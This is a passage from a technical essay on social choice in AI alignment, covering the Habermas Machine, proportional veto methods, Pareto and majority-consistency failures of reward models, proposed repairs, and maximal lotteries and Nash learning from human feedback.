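The choice of $\beta$ in effect sets a voting threshold, though few teams would describe it that way. Halpern and colleagues show that in the ideal case, an answer with a higher Borda score always gains more relative to its starting probability. The raters therefore determine which answers gain probability, but how common an answer ends up also depends on how likely it was under the reference model.

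A developer could cancel the head start by subtracting $\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(y)$ from each answer's reward. Doing this for every string of text would be a bad idea, because the reference model's preference for fluent sentences over gibberish is a large part of what makes it useful. It makes more sense to sort the answers into a few substantive positions, such as "for the ban" and "against the ban", and cancel the head start between those. But then the developer has to choose the groups, which raises the same problem as measuring similarity.

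### When AI writes the options

In some recent systems, AI both writes the options and chooses among them. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with different views might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants.

The participants worked in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted group statements from these opinions, another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method picked a winner from the predictions. The members then ranked a few winning drafts and wrote critiques of the top one. The system used these critiques to draft revised statements for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

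Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that more than 56 percent preferred them. Groups were also less divided afterward. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

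That election also largely determines the list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system drew 16 drafts at a time, kept one, and repeated this until it had four for the members to rank. It therefore discarded 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone read them. If the model's predictions about one member are wrong, that person's favorite may never reach the ballot.

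The early evidence on fairness is encouraging but limited. After the opinions stage, the statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, the statements gave minority views somewhat more weight. Chooi and colleagues object that this holds only on average. Schulze's method lets a narrow majority overrule everyone else, so it guarantees the minority nothing in any particular group.

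The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a different concern in a letter that MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes. They suggest that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. If so, high ratings are weaker evidence that the drafts were fair, since participants may have been rating a system they assumed was neutral.

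Generative social choice, a framework that Sara Fish and colleagues developed, tries to limit how much the list of options affects the outcome by considering every statement a model could write. It uses a language model to predict how much a person would like a statement and to write the statement that would best serve a given set of people. It produces a slate of several statements, which a chatbot could use to present different views of a controversy. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the framework's guarantee as proportional representation of people's opinions. Roughly, if a slate has five statements, a like-minded fifth of the population should find one that represents their views. The writing task is the weak point because the guarantee assumes that the model can find the best statement for any set of people, which is much harder than sampling a few drafts.

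### Finding common ground among unlimited statements

Chooi and colleagues look for a single statement instead, and they let minorities veto the ones they like least. Under their criterion, the proportional veto core, 30 percent of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it. In general, a group $T$ out of $n$ people blocks a statement if they all prefer every statement in some set $S$, and

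$$\text{share of statements in } S > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is included to make statements harder to veto, because with infinitely many statements, every one may be vetoed at $\varepsilon = 0$. The smallest $\varepsilon$ at which nobody can veto a statement measures how far that statement falls short of common ground.

Their procedure samples a batch of statements from a language model, then repeatedly draws a new person at random and deletes the remaining statement that person likes least, until one statement is left. The number of samples needed depends on $\varepsilon$ and the desired confidence but not on the size of the population. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, 30 samples are enough to include a suitable statement, but the proof requires about 10,800 to identify one.

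Far smaller samples were enough in the experiments. Each of six political topics had 100 simulated voters. For each voter, a language model wrote one statement and ranked all 100 statements. The selection rules used only 20 voters' rankings of 20 statements. On abortion, a similar veto method chose statements with an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for Schulze's method, 0.0203 for instant runoff and 0.0865 for plurality. On all six topics, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random.

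The veto method was bound to do well, since the researchers scored every rule by the criterion that this method aims to satisfy, and a gap of one percentage point between it and Schulze's method is small. The results for statements that a language model wrote from scratch are more informative. These are the average values of $\varepsilon$ on abortion, where lower is better:

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
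|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| AI told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| AI shown 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| AI shown the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| AI shown descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The AI wrote good compromises for mixed voters even when it had no information about them, but for conservative voters it did worse than chance unless it had descriptions of them. Since the voters were simulated too, the exact numbers may not carry over to real people. But the results give developers good reason to test an option-writing AI on groups whose views differ from its defaults.

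The veto approach conflicts with independence of clones. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement insulting a minority. If voters see the summaries as interchangeable, a clone-independent rule effectively counts them as one option. Under Schulze's method, the insult then wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the proportional veto, just over 1 percent of the voters can block the insult, because they prefer 99 percent of the statements to it.

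The two criteria therefore conflict on whether repetition carries information. If a model repeats an answer because of a quirk in its sampling, the copies should be ignored, but if it repeats the answer because it represents what most people could accept, the copies are a reasonable measure of how extreme the alternatives are. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang worked on both the repair that discounts repetition and the veto criterion that relies on it.

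When a rule relies on repetition, it matters a great deal where the statements come from. Chooi and colleagues point out that a neutral rule implicitly gives every option the same weight, which can go badly wrong when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one likes only 1. Those two numbers are a vanishingly small share of the options, so some rules may ignore both and pick a number that no voter likes.

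The researchers suggest sampling options from a source that voters broadly accept, such as a language model before preference training, or drawing voters at random and writing a statement from each one's point of view. The second method seems better for contested questions because it gives each person an equal share of the list, but it still needs a model that can represent everyone's views reasonably well.

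### When options deserve unequal treatment

Developers often have good reasons to violate neutrality on purpose, most clearly for safety. OpenAI's hard rules against helping people build weapons, for example, apply no matter how many users would prefer a helpful answer. Raters who compare two responses may not recognize dangerous technical details, and the victims of an attack have no say in the comparison. Wrongly allowing an answer can also do more harm than wrongly excluding one, since a developer can restore a harmless answer but can't undo an attack.

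The usual reply is that whoever defines "unsafe" can use the word to remove anything inconvenient. A developer can partly answer this objection by defining the limit by what an option does, and applying it regardless of who proposed the option or which side it favors. The rule can then treat all options within the limit evenly. A ban on instructions for making nerve agents easily passes this test, but a ban on "divisive" political answers probably doesn't, because people who disagree about politics will also disagree about which answers are divisive.

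Rights are another reason not to treat all options evenly. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that each person should have the final say over some private matters, such as which books they read, whatever everyone else prefers. A rule that respects such rights must treat options differently depending on what they are about, so it can't be neutral. For a chatbot, this could mean that no majority can authorize it to reveal someone's medical history. Critics can reply that people disagree about which rights exist and where they end, so voting on a list of rights may only shift the dispute to what belongs on the list. That disagreement is a reason to settle the list openly and in advance, but it hardly justifies letting a majority vote on one person's medical records.

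The case for favoring the status quo is more practical, because people build habits and products around a model's current behavior and frequent reversals disrupt them. A higher threshold for change also limits the drift McKelvey described. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that if voters' ideal points are spread smoothly enough around a center, there is always some option that no challenger can beat when winning requires 64 percent of the vote.

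But a higher threshold also protects bad policies and favors whoever made the first decision. A company that consulted the public on its current defaults can reasonably require a large majority to overturn them. The head start that the reference model gives an answer is much harder to defend, because it often reflects little more than how common the answer was in the training text.

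## Respecting unanimous and majority judgments in reward learning

If every rater prefers one response to another, a reward model that scores them the other way round is hard to justify. Ordinary training can produce such a model even from complete rankings by raters who never make a mistake. This is because the model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so it can't set each response's score independently.

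Two of the criteria on Ge and colleagues' list matter most here. For a reward model $r$, they are:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers $y$ to $z$, then $r(y) > r(z)$.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, then the scores follow it.

If each response's score could be set independently, Bradley–Terry training would rank responses by Borda score and so satisfy Pareto optimality. It would still violate majority consistency, as in the earlier example, where B came first although three of the five raters preferred A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls this kind of result counterintuitive. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a Condorcet winner doesn't always get the highest score.

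### Scores as weighted sums

Ge and colleagues study the simplest kind of reward model that can score new responses. Each response $y$ has a feature vector $x_y$, a list of $d$ numbers that describe it, and the reward model has one weight per feature. The score is the dot product of the two lists:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot x_y = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}$$

Training can change only the weights $\theta$. Some developers build reward models in roughly this way. They remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the output of the remaining layers as features, and fit a new linear layer on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that training often adjusts the features too, so the linear model is best seen as a convenient special case. Ge and colleagues also assume that each rater's ranking comes from some set of weights. The model could therefore match any one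 rater's ranking perfectly, and problems arise only when it has to combine several.

For each rater and each pair of responses, training adds a penalty that depends on how far the rejected response's score exceeds the preferred one's. For a gap of $t$, the Bradley–Terry penalty is $\log(1 + e^t)$. This penalty is convex, which means that each equal increase in $t$ adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Ge and colleagues prove that every convex penalty that never falls as $t$ rises can violate both criteria, provided that some gap has a lower penalty than a tie. The same is true of strictly convex penalties, even if they fall somewhere. The result covers nearly every penalty in common use, because convex penalties are easy to minimize. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains a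 wrong value but can be corrected.

An obvious response is to train on the majority's judgment for each pair instead of on every rater's vote. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule based only on majority judgments can guarantee Pareto optimality. In ordinary voting, though, Copeland's rule uses only majority judgments and always satisfies Pareto optimality.

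Their proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, M, has a value of 0.2 on all four. Whatever the weights are, M scores at most 0.8 times the largest weight (ignoring signs), while one of the other eight scores that full weight, so no linear model can rank M first.

Now suppose that a majority of five raters prefers M to each of the other eight responses. The rule still has to rank at least one of them above M. For each response it could rank above M, Ge and colleagues find five raters who produce exactly the same majorities and all prefer M to that response. A rule that uses only the majorities can't distinguish these raters from others with the same majorities, so it may rank a response above M even though every rater prefers M.

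### Why the best fit can overrule everyone

These theorems show that failures exist, but not why training would lead to a wrong answer that nobody asked for. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with an example of one rater and three responses. Suppose the rater's weights are (0.2, 1) and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.05, 0.05). The rater scores them 0.2, 0 and 0.04, and so ranks them a, c, b.

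Suppose also that training may only use weights of length 1, meaning that $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 = 1$. The best-fitting weights are then about (1.00, 0.02). They give c a score of about −0.05, below b's score of 0, which contradicts the only rater there is. The penalties show why:

| Comparison | Penalty with the rater's own weights, scaled to length 1 | Penalty with the best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|
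| a over b | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Total | 1.89 | 1.33 |

Since c and b have almost the same features, weights of length 1 can change the penalty for that pair by at most 0.07, but they can change the penalty for a against b by a full point. Training therefore uses the weights' limited length to separate a from the other two. Ranking c above b would raise the total penalty to at least 1.49.

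The best fit ranks all three responses correctly once training can use weights of length about 5.3 or more. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement among raters has much the same effect as a limit on length. If two of three raters prefer one response to another, the penalty for that pair is lowest when the scores differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and rises if they move further apart. Disputed pairs therefore keep the scores small even without a limit on length.

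Four responses and three raters are enough to show this:

| Response | Features | Score from raters 1 and 2, weights (4, 1) | Score from rater 3, weights (−2, −1) | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| X | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (0.05, −0.15) | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

All three raters prefer Z to Y, but the fitted model ranks Y above Z. The model also violates majority consistency, because raters 1 and 2 both rank the responses W, X, Z, Y, and the model could have produced that ranking. The model can rank Z above Y only if W scores more than three times as high as X, and fitting the split votes on the other pairs moves the scores away from that ratio. If each response had its own free score, training would have put Z well above Y, since Z has 5 Borda points and Y has 2.

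In both examples, training sacrifices accuracy on a pair of nearly identical responses. These mistakes can still matter because responses with similar features can have different consequences, as the drug doses of 5 and 50 mg showed. Under Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, which counts only preferences above a chosen margin, neither mistake would count as a violation if the margin were 0.1. Halpern and colleagues add that training can also neglect a difference because few comparisons involve it, even when the two responses are not similar.

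### Why a richer reward model doesn't settle it

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the restrictive linear model with a more flexible one isn't enough to guarantee either criterion. They prove that reward models built from polynomials can violate both, whatever degree is fixed in advance. Their counterexample needs only two features and three raters, but the number of responses grows with the degree, from 4 at degree 1 to 112 at degree 10. Fitting the extra responses uses up the model's flexibility, so it can't also fit the pair on which the raters are unanimous.

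They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer can violate Pareto optimality, for any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on the weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These results don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes. The risk depends on how many responses the model must rank relative to its flexibility. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear model with $d$ features can produce any ranking of up to $d + 1$ responses, provided the responses' feature vectors are affinely independent.

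Better features also can't help with majorities that form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example of three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next with probability 2/3. A reward model that uses only one of their two features gives two of the responses the same score, so it predicts an even split between them. A model that uses both features can give all three different scores, but it still can't match the votes. Each response would have to score 0.69 higher than the next, and score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

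Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into a part that richer features reduce and a part caused by cycles that richer features expose. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. I don't think this is a reason to discard features.

A model can always ignore an extra feature, so the higher loss must come from how the scores were fitted, not from a limit on what richer features can express.

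### Four repairs

Ge and colleagues' own solution is a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which builds a ranking from the top down:

1. For every pair, find out which response the majority prefers and whether the raters are unanimous.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote.
3. Go through the responses from the highest Copeland score down, until some weights can put one of them first without reversing any unanimous pair.
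4. Fix that response in first place, and repeat the search for second place and every place after it.

Each check in the third step is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Ranking 1,000 responses may require solving about 500,000 of these programs. The rule satisfies both criteria, always ranks a majority's favorite first, and never demotes a winner because a rater moved it up. For the four responses above, it returns the ranking W, X, Z, Y.

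The guarantee assumes that each rater's ranking can be reproduced by some set of weights. Any such ranking respects every unanimous pair, so the search always has at least one available. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights respect every unanimous pair, the rule can't fill even the first place and returns nothing. A developer can't check the assumption without collecting complete rankings. The rule itself needs only the majority's choice on each pair and whether it was unanimous, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from samples.

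The rule can also change a ranking when a developer pools data. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the rule produces the same ranking for a group of five raters and a separate group of three, with option a first and b second. When the developer combines all eight, b comes first. A company that ran the same study in two countries and got the same ranking from both would have trouble explaining why the combined data gave a different one.

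Training on majority labels is much simpler. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for data with several votes per pair. With free scores, the resulting Copeland ranking satisfies both criteria and puts any Condorcet winner first. But Ge and colleagues' theorem implies that training on majority labels can still overrule a unanimous group when the scores use shared weights.

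Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why preference training works so well despite violating so many axioms. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which is automatically the majority label, so ordinary training already follows the majority labels. That majority is only among the collected labels, however, and even panels of three raters often miss the population's majority. With one random rater per pair, training on the labels leads back, on average, to the Borda ranking. A designer who wants to follow the population's majorities has to pay for several raters per pair.

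Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change which comparisons go into it. In the linear model, a comparison affects training only through the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The direction of that difference determines which raters prefer which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, training satisfies Pareto optimality for every pair, including pairs that nobody has judged. The proof requires at least two raters whose preference vectors point in different directions, and it covers Bradley–Terry training and many other convex losses.

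Their argument is geometric. With evenly spread comparisons, turning the fitted weights closer to a rater's own weights, without changing their length, always lowers that rater's penalty. Suppose the fitted weights point the wrong way along a direction on which all raters agree. Turning them far enough toward that direction would bring them closer to every rater's weights and lower every penalty, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

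Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions, and a repair that helps one criterion can hurt the other. In the example with four responses, if the developer divides each feature difference by its length without adding any comparisons, the fitted ranking becomes W, Z, Y, X. Z is now above Y, as all three raters prefer, but X has dropped below both, although two of the three raters prefer X to each.

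Equalizing the lengths takes one line of code, but covering the directions evenly is much harder. A reward model may have hundreds of features, and a realistic set of responses won't differ in every combination of them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for directions the data covers poorly, then reweighting the data or collecting more. They also show that covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary.

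Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and let the scores depart slightly from the linear model. They add an adjustment, or slack, to each response's score:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

Their method first removes any majority cycles. It orders the responses by how many majority votes they lose, fewest first, and drops each majority that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, any response that beats $y$ also beats $z$. The method then minimizes the total slack needed to put every remaining pair in the right order. A solution always exists and satisfies both criteria for the responses in the data.

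A new response has no slack of its own, however, so a deployed model can use only the weights. The researchers therefore add a charge for pairs that the weights alone get wrong, and discard the slack after training. They tested this on rankings by groups of five people from the Habermas Machine experiments. With 500 questions and 768 features per statement, these are the shares of pairs that each method put in the wrong order:

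| Pairs | Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | Slack method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24 percent | 0.44 percent |
| Other majorities | 22.71 percent | 1.72 percent |
| All | 17.51 percent | 1.39 percent |

The researchers report an overall reduction of 16.12 percent, but that figure is in percentage points. Compared with ordinary training, the method removed about 92 percent of the violations.

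Two features of the experiment are good reasons to discount this result. The researchers measured violations on the statements they had used for training, so the result doesn't show how the weights would order new statements. They also limited every weight to between −1 and 1. This hurts ordinary training, which needs large score differences to lower its loss, much more than a method that only needs differences of 0.00001.

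The advantage also shrank when the researchers compressed the features from 768 to 150. The overall violation rate was then 23.5 percent for the slack method and 25.7 percent for ordinary training. In all four tests with 500 questions and compressed features, ordinary training reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the slack method did. A likely reason is that the slack method penalizes reversing a vote of three to two as much as reversing a vote of five to zero, while the Bradley–Terry loss counts every rater. A designer who cares most about unanimity could increase the penalty for reversing unanimous pairs.

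### When unanimity is worth enforcing

Pareto optimality applies to a pair of responses only when every rater prefers the same one, so even with a thousand raters, one careless click can make it irrelevant to that pair. Unanimity becomes very unlikely as the number of raters grows. If each rater independently has a 95 percent chance of preferring the better response, 20 raters all prefer it 36 percent of the time, and 100 raters less than 1 percent of the time. Going by Nasipuri and colleagues' percentages, the five raters in the Habermas Machine data were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs.

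Halpern and colleagues defend the criterion as a minimum standard, since a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible consensus. Violations are therefore worth testing for, but the criterion offers little protection in a large study. A more useful test would cover pairs on which at least 90 percent of raters agree. Such large majorities rarely conflict. Every consistent rater must reject at least one step of any cycle, so a cycle in which every step has 90 percent support needs at least ten options.

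Unanimity is much more common when the voters are a few written principles, an interpretation Hollender and Kraiczy propose for methods such as Constitutional AI. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, Pareto optimality requires it to score higher. Even three unrelated principles would agree on a quarter of all pairs of responses. The linear model is also more plausible here, because there is some evidence that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their feature space. But full agreement could again be rare with the 75 principles of the public constitution.

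A violation is also harder to excuse in this setting, because no principle favors the winning response. But agreement among the principles can mislead if the list omits something important. If nobody included privacy, a response that reveals someone's address could beat a more discreet one on every principle, and the criterion would require the reward model to prefer the response that reveals the address.

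Majority consistency doesn't carry over nearly as well. Principles, unlike people, have no claim to equal treatment, and few developers would let two principles about tone outvote one about safety. Weighting the principles can fix this, but then whoever sets the weights decides which principles form a majority.

### What majority consistency leaves out

Even when the voters are people, majority consistency places no constraint on the ranking if majorities form a cycle among any of the responses. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example in which one response beats each of three others by two votes to one, while those three beat each other in a cycle. No ranking agrees with every majority, so majority consistency doesn't require the rule to put the clear winner first. A designer who wants that has to also require Condorcet consistency.

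Xiao and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even with only three raters. The criterion is therefore more useful for short lists of answers to one prompt than for everything a model might write.

Where the majorities do form a ranking, the criterion can require abrupt changes. Hollender and Kraiczy imagine raters who each hold one of two sets of weights. If 51 percent hold the first set, majority consistency requires the model to adopt it completely, and if two percent of the raters then switch, the model has to adopt the other set. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, since a mixture would be better in many applications. I think they are right about tone or length, where a mixture makes sense, but not about refusals, because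 a model can't partly refuse a request.

The criterion also ignores how much each choice matters to people, so it would let the well-off majority in the college admissions example remove the information about grants. It conflicts with rules meant to give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of such rules and shows that all of them violate majority consistency except in a limiting case.

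## Choosing between majority rule, total welfare and proportional shares

Two rules can treat all raters and all options equally, follow every unanimous preference, and still serve different goals. Suppose a recipe chatbot can leave out allergy warnings (option A) or include them (option B). Sixty of its 100 users find the warnings slightly annoying and would each gain 1 point of well-being from A. The other 40 cook for someone with an allergy and would each gain 5 points from B. Nobody gains anything from the option they like less.

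| Aim | Behavior | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Always A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total welfare | Always B | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Proportional shares | A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent | 36 | 80 | 116 |

Pareto optimality can't decide between these behaviors, because neither option has everyone's support. The designer has to choose the aim.

### Majority rule when majorities form a cycle

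With two options, majority rule simply gives A. When majorities form a cycle, as they do among the 23 raters, every option loses to some other option, and the maximal lottery responds with probabilities. It comes from a game. Two players each secretly pick a reply, and each player's payoff is the number of raters who prefer their reply minus the number who prefer the opponent's:

| Player's pick | Opponent picks A | Opponent picks B | Opponent picks C |
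|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 7 | −3 | 0 |

In this zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who always picks the same reply will lose to an opponent who notices. A maximal lottery is a mix of replies that no opponent can beat on average.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of A, B and C in the mix. An opponent who picks A earns $b - 7c$ on average against this mix, one who picks B earns $3c - a$, and one who picks C earns $7a - 3b$. None of these averages may be positive. Setting all three to zero gives $b = 7c$ and $a = 3c$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

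B comes up most often because it is the only option that beats C, and a mix with a lot of A would lose badly to C.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also cites a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that no other rule satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. But according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, an option can become less likely when someone moves it up in their ranking. Suppose two of the four raters who rank the replies A, C, B change to A, B, C. B's lead over C grows from 3 to 7, and the same calculation now gives A and B 7/15 each and C 1/15. B's probability drops from 64 to 47 percent because ranking B above C weakened C, which was the main threat to A.

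### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list everything a language model might write and count the majorities. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore train the model by playing the game. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses side by side and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. A preference model can represent a cycle, because no response has a score of its own. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that does best against its most dangerous opponent $\pi'$:

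$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. *Jackpot!* proves that this equilibrium is also the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random.

During training, the model and an opponent each write a response, and the preference model's comparison of the two determines the reward. In one version the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, and in another it is a running average of the model's past versions. As in ordinary training, the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) sets up the same game for diffusion models, which many image generators use.

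Munos and colleagues illustrate how the Nash solution differs from ordinary training with three types of people and three replies, X, Y and Z. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Type 1 prefers Y to X, type 2 prefers X to Z, and type 3 prefers Z to Y. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, ordinary training with no penalty always gives X. If the shares change to 36, 32 and 32 percent, it always gives Y. The Nash solution only moves from 35 percent X, 35 percent Y and 30 percent Z to 32, 32 and 36 percent.

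*Jackpot!* tested whether a language model can learn such a mix. It trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favorite color. Each training set held 2,048 comparisons from an invented population. One copy used ordinary preference training and another used self-play preference optimization, a close relative of Nash learning.

| Invented population | Ordinary training | Self-play training |
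|---|---|---|
| Three people rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five people, choosing only between red and blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | One arbitrary color every time | Each color about a third of the time |

The first population has the same structure as the five raters who separated the Borda count from Copeland's rule. Ordinary training switched from red to blue when the team removed green, which was nobody's first choice. All these results match the theory, so the method works in principle. But the model had only three one-word answers to choose from, and the data covered each pair of colors hundreds of times. Finding the equilibrium among all the essays a model could write is much harder.

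### How majority rule treats minorities

The main complaint about majority rule is that it shuts minorities out, and a maximal lottery does the same unless majorities form a cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* considers two options, A and B, that are almost tied. If 50.1 percent of raters prefer A, both ordinary training and Nash learning, without a penalty to restrain them, always give A. If 0.2 percent of raters then switch to B, both methods always give B.

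The penalty softens this. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, Nash learning multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $e^{\beta(p - 1/2)}$. With a 60 to 40 split and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model gives A about 73 percent of the time when $\beta = 10$ and more than 99 percent of the time when $\beta = 50$. So the minority may still get some of what it wants, but how much depends on the penalty.

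Defenders of majority rule can reply that any fixed answer disappoints someone, and the majority's choice disappoints the fewest people. That is a good reply when everyone has about the same amount at stake, but a much weaker one for the allergy warnings, where each person who loses would have gained five times as much as each person who wins.

### Total welfare from comparisons alone

A designer who wants to maximize total welfare should include the warnings, but the designer sees only that raters voted 60 to 40 against them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much welfare a rule can lose because it uses only comparisons. They measure this loss by the rule's distortion, which is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the rule delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A rule with a distortion of 3 may deliver only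 a third of the best achievable average welfare.

They assume that each option $x$ has a value $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for person $i$, who picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(u_i(x) - u_i(y))}}$$

The parameter $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose what they value more. At $\eta = 0$ they choose at random, and at $\eta = 4.6$ they pick the best possible option over the worst possible one 99 percent of the time.

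Noisy choices carry information about how much people care, because someone with a weak preference will often pick the other option. Dividing the example's gains by five to fit this model makes B worth 1 to each person in the minority and A worth 0.2 to each person in the majority. At $\eta = 4.6$, people in the majority pick A 71 percent of the time, while people in the minority almost always pick B. A then wins 43 percent of all comparisons, so majority rule picks B, as a welfare maximizer would. At $\eta = 10$, people in the majority pick A 88 percent of the time. A wins 53 percent of the comparisons, so majority rule picks A and delivers only 30 percent of the achievable welfare.

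Gölz and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery's distortion is exactly

$$D = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

The Borda count, and therefore idealized Bradley–Terry training, has a distortion greater than $D$ but at most $D^2$. When $\eta$ is large, this distortion is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the distortion of the maximal lottery.

| $\eta$ | Chance of picking the best possible option over the worst | Maximal lottery's distortion | Upper limit for the Borda count |
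|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 percent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88 percent | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99 percent | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | Over 99.99 percent | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for the maximal lottery is short. Let $U$ stand for average value. The curve that turns differences in value into choices lies between straight lines, so the win rate of any policy $\pi$ against the welfare-maximizing policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

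$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \eta\,\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big)$$

where $L = 1/4$ is the curve's slope at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope from 0 to $\eta$. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every opponent, including $\pi^*$, so the left side can't be negative. That gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi) \le L/\ell$, and $L/\ell$ is equal to $D$.

No rule can guarantee less than $D$ if each person answers one comparison and there are many options. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$, and 2.3 percent of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that option at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the strong preferences of a few people offset the weak preferences of the rest. The first group's preferred option has 2.34 times the average value of any other, but the comparisons don't reveal which option it is. If each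 person answers several comparisons, the limit still applies to any rule that doesn't favor an option that loses to every other option.

So in this model, a majoritarian method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare. Nash learning keeps that guarantee when there is a limit on how far the trained model can move from the reference model, provided the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. Ordinary training loses its own guarantee under this limit, and its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$.

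This can happen with just three replies, X, Y and Z. At $\eta = 4.6$, suppose 96 percent of people value Z at 1, X at about 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4 percent value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Suppose also that almost all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y. X wins 4.6 percent of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 4.9 percent, so Y gets the higher score. If the reference model almost never writes Z, training can do little except move probability between X and Y, and it moves probability to Y even though X has about five times the average value.

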